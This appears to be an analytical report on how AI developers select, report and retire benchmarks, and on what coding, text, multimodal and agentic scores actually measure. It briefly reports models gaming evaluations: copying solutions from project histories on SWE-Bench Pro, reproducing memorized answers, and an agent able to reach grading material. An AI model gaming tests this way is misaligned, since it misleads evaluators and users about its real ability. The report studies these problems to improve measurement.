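Saturation is the most familiar reason for replacing a benchmark. Once the leading models all score near the top, the benchmark no longer separates them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that developers were moving from SWE-bench Verified to the harder SWE-Bench Pro because models were approaching the ceiling of the older test, and it made the same switch on its own dashboard. OpenAI now describes FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench as saturated by Astra, which makes them candidates for replacement.

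GPQA Diamond is still in OpenAI's table, although all six models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it. OpenAI probably kept it because it allows comparison, as it is one of only seven rows in which the company had a score for every model. OpenAI also tried to make other rows comparable. It used the official-settings scores for Claude on OSWorld and ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional.

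Developers may keep reporting a test with known errors for the same reason. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflict with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after FutureHouse's report. OpenAI still included the benchmark in September 2026, with Astra almost eight points behind Fable 5.1. The errors and the lower score were both reasons to drop it, so OpenAI presumably kept it because readers expect to see it.

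Developers also choose tests that resemble the work they want to sell their models for. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has the heading "A new standard for professional work", and its highlighted benchmarks include multistep office tasks and legal assignments. Anthropic presents Fable 5.2 as a model for the most difficult technical challenges. Vonk found that the largest gains in Anthropic's table were on long, unsupervised work, where scores rose from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index and from 27.6% to 64.9% on simulated robotics.

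Cost probably influences developers' choice of benchmarks more than they admit. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends tests like GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI calls this approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". Cost may be why the Astra table omits GDPval, but the remark is evidence only that such tests are expensive, and there could be other reasons for the omission.

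No company says it chose a benchmark because its model did well on it, so the evidence for this motive is indirect. Astra leads in 21 of the 27 rows that include a rival, ties in one and trails in five. Fable 5.2 has the top score on 13 of Anthropic's 14 benchmarks, by Vonk's count. But a new flagship ought to beat older rivals on most tests, regardless of how its maker chooses them.

A better check is to compare a developer's highlights with a selection made by someone else. Artificial Analysis, an evaluation firm, uses the same set of tests for every developer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Fable 5.2. On Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI highlighted, Astra led Fable by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America. The article also includes OpenAI's note that Fable's result leaves out nine tasks on which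 a fallback model had answered. Both results can be correct, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's highlights would wrongly conclude that Astra also leads Fable on the wider set of tests.

### How OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of a developer dropping a benchmark over its quality is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had made itself. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. It published this set in August 2024, and developers came to routinely include it in the results tables they publish when they launch a model.

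By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models were at fault for the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that were missing from the task description. One task, for example, could be passed only with a function named "get_annotation", but the description didn't include that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. One such task was based on a fix for three bugs, but its description covered only one of them. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

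OpenAI audited only the problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It found errors in about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The top model had already scored 80.9%.

Some models did know things that the tasks didn't tell them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the Django project had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to test what GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. GPT-5 had the reference solutions and could prompt each model for up to 15 turns per task.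 All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini reproduced details of a task's description and the official fix when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI published examples but no rates, so its report doesn't show which model had memorized the most or how many points memorization added to the scores.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, which CAIS describes as a harder set of 731 public tasks in four programming languages.

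In July, less than five months after recommending SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, OpenAI published a similar audit of it. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

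A model can score 80.3% on a test with 30% broken tasks because some broken tasks can still be passed. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too lax and passed incomplete fixes. Memorized solutions may also have raised the score. Because the flaws could raise scores as well as lower them, subtracting 30% would not correct for them.

Others had found similar problems. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a user of the forum LessWrong who had checked the entire set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable and complained that the benchmark's maintainers had not replied. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The research group Epoch AI labels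 the older benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI did not name a successor this time and asked for new benchmarks written for the purpose by experienced developers. In September, it reported Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, two FrontierCode scores, an Artificial Analysis index and an internal database migration test in the coding section of the Astra table.

### Marketing or necessity

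Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" and that the tests are marketing tools as much as scientific ones. They point to the low overlap, the shifting labels, the tests that companies write for their own models and the indifference to published errors. Some benchmarks in the 2026 tables also come from the developer's customers, which is another reason for suspicion. Cognition made FrontierCode, and Harvey LAB-AA carries the name of the legal AI company Harvey. OpenAI's September launch post quoted executives from both companies praising Astra. The companies that write these tests have an interest in the results, but that doesn't make the tests unfair, and Astra narrowly trailed Claude models on FrontierCode.

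Keeping a fixed list of benchmarks may be impractical. If scores on a benchmark rise from 23% to 80% in eight months, it has little room left to measure improvement by the time a second generation of models can report it. Companies that sell different products also have good reason to test different capabilities. Artificial Analysis, which has no model to sell, has to keep changing its tests too. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on its index in September. In November, Artificial Analysis put GPT-6.2 Sol at 57 and called it level with GPT-6 Astra, so the index must have become harder in between.

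The reply explains why developers start and stop using benchmarks, but not why so many benchmarks appear in only one company's announcements or why xAI relabeled a coding test. Tests that developers write themselves could fit either account. OpenAI argues for privately written tasks because public ones leak into training data, and its own audit supports this. But outsiders can't check private tests, so using them to avoid contamination makes favoritism harder to rule out.

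Either account could also explain why OpenAI retired the two benchmarks. When it retired SWE-Bench Pro, the top score was the 80.3% that Anthropic had reported for Fable 5, so OpenAI was discrediting a test on which a rival did very well. But outsiders had found many of the same faults, and OpenAI had already retired a benchmark of its own in February, so the quality explanation seems stronger here. Few other benchmarks have been audited in this much detail, so for most dropped benchmarks there is no way to tell which account is right.

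Better evidence would not be hard to produce. A developer could publish its list of benchmarks before it knew the final model's scores, and then report every result. When it dropped a benchmark, it could report the new model's score on it one last time, so that readers could see whether the model had fallen behind. Outsiders could help by running new models on the tests that developers have abandoned. The charge that companies choose benchmarks for marketing is right if they mostly drop tests on which they trail, while scores are still far from the ceiling and nobody has found serious errors. The reply to that charge is right if they drop saturated and faulty tests whether they lead or trail.

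## What do text, multimodal and agentic benchmarks measure?

GPT-6 Astra's 96.0% on GPQA Diamond means it chose the right letter on about 190 of 198 science questions. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether Astra is good at science. How well the score indicates that depends on what the tasks look like, how the grader works, and whether a model could score well without the broader ability.

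### Text benchmarks and their graders

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It is a hard subset of the 448 questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote for GPQA. A question might describe a series of chemical reactions and ask which of four compounds is the final product. Grading only requires comparing letters, and random guessing scores 25% on average.

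Even with a grader this simple, the score depends partly on whether a model finishes its reply within the length limit and in the required format. *The Metanym Game* (2026) gave the test to twelve models, capped the length of their replies, and required each reply to end with a line such as "Answer: C". Gemini 3.1 Pro often reached the cap before answering. It got 82 of the 198 questions right (41%), but 103 of its replies contained no readable answer, and the grader counted those as wrong. Of the other 95 replies, 86% were right. The researchers raised the cap and repeated the failed questions, but the first score would have made the model look weak at science.

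The usual human baseline for Diamond is misleading. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access, but *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that those figures are for the full set of 448 questions. Diamond keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The checkers would therefore score 100% on Diamond, so a model's lead over the experts' 65% means little.

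Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of them are mathematics. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 14% of the questions require an image and 24% are multiple choice, with at least five options. Random guessing would therefore score at most about 5% overall. A human baseline is hard to define because nobody is an expert in all the subjects.

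The other 76% of HLE's questions are "exact match", which means the model must write its own short answer. A program that grades these answers by comparing text can mark correct ones wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PHYBench, a physics benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol answered that the tension in a rope was P/(3√6), where P is a weight. The answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity, but the grading program gave Sol zero.

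HLE avoids most such mistakes by using another model as the grader. Phan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini the question, the response and the official answer, and told it to judge only whether the two answers match, without solving the problem itself. This keeps a weaker model from rejecting an expert's answer, but the grader will also rely on the official answer when it is wrong.

### Wrong answer keys

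Many of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are disputed. In FutureHouse's review of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, an AI agent and outside experts found published evidence against 29 ± 3.7% of the official answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the review covered 321 questions, and that the literature supported only about half of the answers while the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

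Some simple arithmetic shows what this does to a score. Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *a* the share of the other questions that a model gets right, and *m* how often the model gives the same wrong answer as a wrong key. Then:

score = *a* × (1 − *e*) + *m* × *e*

If 29% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer would score 71%, or between 67% and 75% given FutureHouse's margin of error. To score 85%, a model would have to match the key on nearly half of the questions where the key is wrong. It might do this by memorizing the key or by sharing the question writers' mistakes, and in either case 85% would be worse evidence of knowledge than 71%.

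The table applies the formula to three estimates for HLE, assuming that every disputed key is wrong and that the model never matches a wrong key.

| Estimate | Share of disputed keys | Score of a perfect model | What a score of 60% means on the sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues, whole exam | 15.4% | 84.6% | 70.9% |
| Phan and colleagues, biology, chemistry and health | 18% | 82% | 73.2% |
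| FutureHouse, chemistry and biology | 29% | 71% | 84.5% |

Phan and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 18% and 29% to differences in method. When they counted a question as disputed after a single reviewer objected, their own figure rose from 18% to 25%. Using several reviewers and letting the question's author reply seems the better procedure. But even 18% is a lot for an exam on which companies compete over a few points. FutureHouse's figure applies to only 321 questions, so by itself it would lower the highest achievable score on the whole exam by less than four points.

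The organizers' method of collecting questions probably made the problem worse. They accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it, and a model will usually be marked wrong on a question with a wrong answer key. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. If 5% of the attempts had wrong keys and the models never matched those keys, all 3,500 would reach review and make up about 27% of the 13,000. Expert reviewers then narrowed the set, but the organizers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

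Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba checked the whole exam for *HLE-Verified* (2026). They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the text-only questions whose wording or answer changed, and by 10 points on the full text-only set. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of that set. The same calculation for six other models gives 24% to 29%. FutureHouse's estimate may therefore be about right for the whole exam, though some of these changes only repaired notation.

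Removing bad questions can also inflate a model's score. Ansari and colleagues' audit of the physics part of HLE raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7% but cut the number of questions from 202 to 116. Sol had the equivalent of about 95 right answers before and 91 after, so nearly all of the rise came from dropping questions. The auditors also checked only questions that Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs, so any faulty question it passed at least once would have stayed in. The true figure is probably somewhat below 78.7%, though still far above 47.3%.

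Evaluators who know a benchmark's error rate can rescale its scores. Epoch AI does this in its index of model capabilities by setting the score expected from guessing to zero and the highest possible score to one. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers. A perfect model would score 57% on those tiers, so a raw score of 50% becomes 88% after rescaling.

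GPQA Diamond seems to have fewer wrong answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical search for wrong keys that flagged six of 165 questions from the test. On such questions, weak models tend to guess at random, while strong ones agree on an option that the key marks as wrong. This could mean that the key is wrong or that the question misleads strong models. If all six keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 96%, which is Astra's score.

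### Multimodal benchmarks

MMMU-Pro has 1,730 college-level questions in 30 subjects, with pictures such as charts, maps and chemical structures. Each question appears twice, once as text with a picture and once as a screenshot or photo that contains both. The overall score is the average of the two versions. Most questions have ten options, and guessing scores between 12% and 13%. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) estimates that human experts would score 73% to 85%. The researchers calculated this range from experts' results on the older MMMU rather than testing people on the new version, and chose options at random where the experts had left no working.

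Yue and colleagues built the new version of MMMU because models could answer some of the original questions without the picture. One question showed a cartoon about the Grange, a 19th-century American farmers' organization, and asked which group had supported it most strongly. Llama 3, which can't process images, correctly chose "Western farmers". To filter out such questions, they had four text-only models answer each question ten times, and removed any that at least three of the four usually got right.

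Video-MME similarly tests models on video, with 2,700 questions about 900 videos, some of them an hour long. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

Testers find out how much a model relies on the picture with a no-image control, in which they ask the same questions without the picture and compare the scores. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) applied this control to four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The six benchmarks included MMMU-Pro and Video-MME, so filtering out questions that older text-only models could answer had not stopped newer models from answering many questions without the picture.

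Guessing explains only part of this. A model that scores 80% on a four-option test would get about 25% by choosing at random, which is 31% of its original score. The questions themselves must also contain clues. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

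A model's score without the picture also depends on what the tester tells it. Asadi and colleagues didn't tell the models that the picture was missing, and the models often described one anyway. When the researchers told a model that there was no picture and asked it to guess, its score fell. A control that asks for guesses may therefore underestimate how much a model can answer from the text.

The newest results vary widely in how much models' scores depend on the images. In *HumanVQA* (November 2026), models scored 57% to 94% on 960 questions with the image and 49% to 60% without it, so seeing the image added at most eight points for the lowest-scoring model and at least 34 for the highest-scoring one. A month earlier, researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on the 522 visual tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), where it scored 53.6% with the pictures and 6.6% without them, or 12% of its original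 score. The few tasks it passed without pictures included a yes-or-no question about whether a musician could reach the conductor, and a question whose wording (rescue workers clearing a "muddy channel") almost gave away that there had been a flood.

A correct answer without the picture shows that the picture wasn't necessary, but the model may still use it when it is there. A high blind score therefore doesn't show that a model can't see. If a model scores 80% with pictures and 60% without, it must have solved at least half of the questions it missed blind, which is decent evidence that it can see. Readers can't work this out from the 80% alone, so developers should report the blind score next to the multimodal score.

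To separate the sources of a score, *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tested each question with image and text, with only the image, with only the text, and with nothing except the answer options. If a model does well on the options alone, they are poorly written.

Seeing a picture and reasoning about it are also different skills. *ScienceArena* (2026) gave 12 models questions from science olympiads, either with the image or with a careful written description of it. The models averaged 72.8% with the image and 71.7% with the description, a difference that could be chance. When all visual information was removed, scores fell by about 23 points. Chemistry was an exception, with scores five points higher with the image than with the description. The test had only 12 questions, so the results are weak evidence about other tests.

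### Agentic benchmarks

On most agentic benchmarks, the grader inspects what the model has changed. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has retired, is still the simplest example of grading by tests. After the model edits a project's code, the grader runs tests that failed because of the bug, which must now pass, and tests that passed before, which must still pass. The model gets no credit if any test fails, and guessing almost never succeeds. There is no human success rate, but the engineers who reviewed the 500 problems for OpenAI judged that 196 would take an experienced programmer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. A high score is therefore mostly evidence that a model can make repairs that would take such a programmer an hour or less.

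OSWorld grades each task by the final state of the computer. The original 2024 version has 369 tasks, such as updating a bookkeeping spreadsheet from a folder of recent transactions. When the model stops, a script opens the saved file or checks the relevant setting. About 30 of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the model should say so, so a program that declared every task impossible would score about 8%. People completed about 72% of the tasks. This isn't comparable with Astra's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, because the tasks are different and Astra's score includes partial credit.

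With partial credit, a model could score 72.6% by finishing 72.6% of the tasks and achieving nothing on the rest, or by getting nearly three quarters of the way through every task and finishing none. The second model would be much less useful to someone who wants an invoice sent. But all-or-nothing credit hides progress on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete only about 67% of 20-step tasks, if its errors were independent and it never corrected them.

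OpenAI's BrowseComp tests web search with 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. In one, the model must identify a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, got help from ascetics and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes. A grader model compares each answer with the key. People who tried the questions without AI gave up on about 70% of them after two hours. OpenAI acknowledges that the benchmark leaves out much of what users need, such as long answers and help with ambiguous requests.

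Small changes in a search task can also change which model scores highest. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports how well agents answered questions from a collection of documents when the evidence was clear and when it was buried. Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol 89.4% to 82.9% with clear evidence but trailed it 77.9% to 78.9% with buried evidence, so "good at finding information" is too vague to describe both results.

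A grader that checks only the result will also accept results that the model reached by an unintended route, such as the solutions that some models copied from project histories on SWE-Bench Pro. Reviewers of other agentic benchmarks have found one that counted empty replies as successes on some tasks, and another where an agent could have scored 100% without solving anything, because it could access the material used for grading. Graders can also mark correct work as wrong, as some of OSWorld's scripts did when websites used in the benchmark changed after its release. An outsider can't detect these problems from the final percentage alone. Finding them usually requires reading the records of what the agent did.

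### Construct validity

All these problems concern construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well the creators of language model benchmarks address construct validity.

The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what it was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring method, and its creators' conclusions. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is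 perfect), so the review's percentages are approximate.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, the creators took their tasks only from data that was easy to get. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to appeared in 53.4% of the papers. The reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as an argument that the tasks resemble real use, so the share with strong evidence must be lower.

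Bean and colleagues use the mathematics competition AIME to show how the choice of tasks can limit the conclusions a benchmark supports. Contestants can't use calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do very well on AIME and still make mistakes with large numbers. Bean and colleagues' review covers conference papers only up to 2024, so it can't show whether the tests that companies now write for themselves are any better. Baack and colleagues examined papers behind five popular benchmarks of general knowledge and found that many said little about construct validity. These papers instead presented results as progress toward artificial general intelligence, although the questions were mostly about science and mathematics.

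*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested the construct validity of 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly, and their rankings should match each other more closely than they match a knowledge benchmark's. But the reasoning benchmarks agreed with the knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. A developer that lists "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores separately may therefore be reporting nearly the same thing twice.

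Desai and colleagues found that, among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. They acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, so tests of two different skills could produce similar rankings because strong models are better at everything. The results show that these benchmarks do a poor job of distinguishing reasoning from knowledge, but don't prove that the two are the same skill. The study left out tasks with more than one turn, so it provides no evidence about agentic tests.

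### From a score to an ability

It is reasonable to conclude from a high score on GPQA Diamond that a model can answer well-posed science questions at a graduate level, though this is a narrow ability. A model could not get 96% by guessing among four options, and the answer keys seem mostly sound. Models are also unlikely to be scoring well mainly by eliminating bad options, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.2% in tests by Ansari and colleagues on 49 condensed matter physics problems that require a definite final answer, most of which experts had repaired. This leaves aside the separate concern that a model may have seen the questions in training.

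The score is much weaker evidence that a model can do a scientist's job. No question on GPQA requires the model to choose a problem, design an experiment or notice that an instrument is broken. Phan and colleagues likewise write that a high score on HLE "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". Models have contributed to new proofs, which are much better evidence of research ability than any exam score.

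It is risky to conclude from a high MMMU-Pro score that a model understands images, because a model can get much of that score without seeing them. Even if the images raised the score a lot, the gain would mostly reflect skill with diagrams in college subjects. For Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The top models scored around 40% in May, and the staff thought people could do the task in well under half an hour. The test was informal and used only one piece of furniture, and newer models may do better. But a buyer who wants a model to guide a warehouse robot would learn more from a test like this than from MMMU-Pro.

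OSWorld's tasks look more like the work that buyers care about, but a high score is evidence only that the model can often make progress on clearly described desktop tasks whose results a script can check. It doesn't show that the model can do office work, which also requires asking what a vague request means, waiting for a colleague's reply, and avoiding damage to files that nobody mentioned. For example, a script that checks only one spreadsheet can't detect that the model has deleted another.

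## What must a reported score state before it can be interpreted?

Testers can raise or lower a model's score a great deal without changing the model or the tasks. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know the model version and its active safeguards, the exact tasks, how the tester turned attempts into a percentage, the compute and time limits, the tools and harness, the grader, anything the tester excluded, and the source of any rival's score. Published results from 2026 show how much each of these can matter.

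### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. On each turn, the model receives a grid of colored cells and a list of legal actions, and it has to play to find out what counts as winning. In its launch table for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported benchmark scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same unpublished games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

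The two harnesses differ in what they keep from the model's earlier steps. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that this harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

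The Provider Adapter instead uses two features of OpenAI's API. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and the other, which OpenAI calls compaction, replaces the history with a summary when a conversation grows too long. When OpenAI turned both on for Sol, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort settings in each harness. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

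| Effort setting | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Runs in the adapter also cost less at every effort setting. Higher effort mostly lowered the cost too, probably because a model that has inferred how a game works needs fewer turns to finish it.

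ARC Prize uses the Standard harness because giving every company's model the same minimal interface makes the scores comparable. ARC Prize also believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI defends the adapter by saying that the company trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task and deploys them that way in its own products, so a harness that discards the reasoning imposes a handicap that most customers don't face. OpenAI also says the two settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

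The adapter score is better evidence for a buyer who will use Astra with these features on, while the Standard score is better for comparing different companies' models. An identical interface can still favor some models, though. This harness lowers the score of a model that does most of its reasoning in private more than the score of one that writes good notes.

Neither argument justifies comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls 62.7% against 7.8% the like-for-like comparison, and says that TNW had itself repeated the 99.9% comparison. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, but didn't say that Sol had not. The launch post also quotes ARC Prize's president as saying that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels,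 a figure that also comes from the adapter.

The same problem recurred with the next generation of models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% with the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the Standard harness, and Faisal gives no adapter score for it. A table of each model's best score would put Fable last of the three, although it scored highest with the Standard harness, the only setup with scores for all three. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels them.

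### Model version and safeguards

Anthropic's filters blocked some questions from reaching Claude Fable 5, so testers had to decide how to score them. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged questions. Most testers used the API, which returned a refusal instead. They could then retry the question on Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure.

Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers. The Batch reports that Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 on roughly 8% of the tasks in the firm's index, and that the firm published the blended score of 64.9 under Fable 5's name. Vals AI, another testing firm, published scores both with fallback answers included and with refusals counted as failures. On its overall index, the two scores were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5 from 93.18% and second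 place to 55.56% and 94th place.

If both GPQA scores come from the same run, the 37.6-point gap between them comes from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Fable 5 would then have answered at most 62.4% of the questions itself and got at least 89% of those right. The lower score is therefore a poor measure of how much science Fable 5 knows, but it is a fair estimate of the score a programmer would get by sending it such questions without a fallback.

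Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long agentic tasks, also reported separate scores for the tasks that Fable 5 ran without the fallback. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. With the fallback tasks included, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%. Scoring only the tasks run without the fallback comes closest to measuring the model itself, but those tasks aren't a random sample, because the filters mostly removed scientific ones.

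A report that gives a blended score must at least state the fallback rate. A chart in The Batch's article shows a 100% fallback rate on a benchmark called ProgramBench, so a blended "Fable 5" score there would depend at least partly on Opus 4.8 for every task.

Scores from a model with fewer safeguards can overstate what the released version will do for customers. OpenAI's launch table lists Fable 5 at 28.4% on the hacking test ExploitGym, but according to a footnote, the score belongs to Mythos 5. OpenAI also ran Astra on ExploitGym and ExploitBench without its production safeguards, and it scored 100% on ExploitBench. Customers could not have reproduced that score because the version on sale refuses to write working attacks.

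### Benchmark version, subset and number of tasks

An ARC-AGI-3 score must state which set of games the model played. In July, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the "semi-private" ones, which ARC Prize shows only to the companies whose models it tests. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize expects models to do better on the semi-private games because the public ones are harder, but Sol did worse. Its training data may have included material about the public games, or the difference may be chance.

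Version numbers matter for the same reason. The Artificial Analysis index became harder between September and November, and the version in OpenAI's charts changed from v4.1.1 to v5.0.1.

Readers also need the number of tasks to judge how much one result can move the score. OpenAI's ExploitBench (June–August 2026) has only 20 software flaws, so each is worth five points. Astra had an error rate of 4.2% on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, but the system card "doesn't even include the number of test items", the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune, as TNW reports. That rate could mean one error in 24 answers or 420 in 10,000, and the second would be far better evidence.

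### Metric and number of attempts

An ARC-AGI-3 score measures how many actions a model needs on each level relative to a human baseline, not the share of games it wins. A score of 100% means that the model finished every level with no more actions than the baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Excluding the people who failed a level makes the standard harder to meet.

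ARC Prize also states that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is easy to misread as a typical human score. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness may therefore exceed the average person's score, though the two figures come from different sets of games.

The number of attempts can change a score even more. Suppose a tester runs a model *n* times on one task and *c* of the attempts succeed. The usual estimate of the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

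pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose only failures. With ten attempts and three successes, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. A developer could truthfully report either number for the same ten attempts. For a whole benchmark, the tester calculates pass@k for each task and averages the results.

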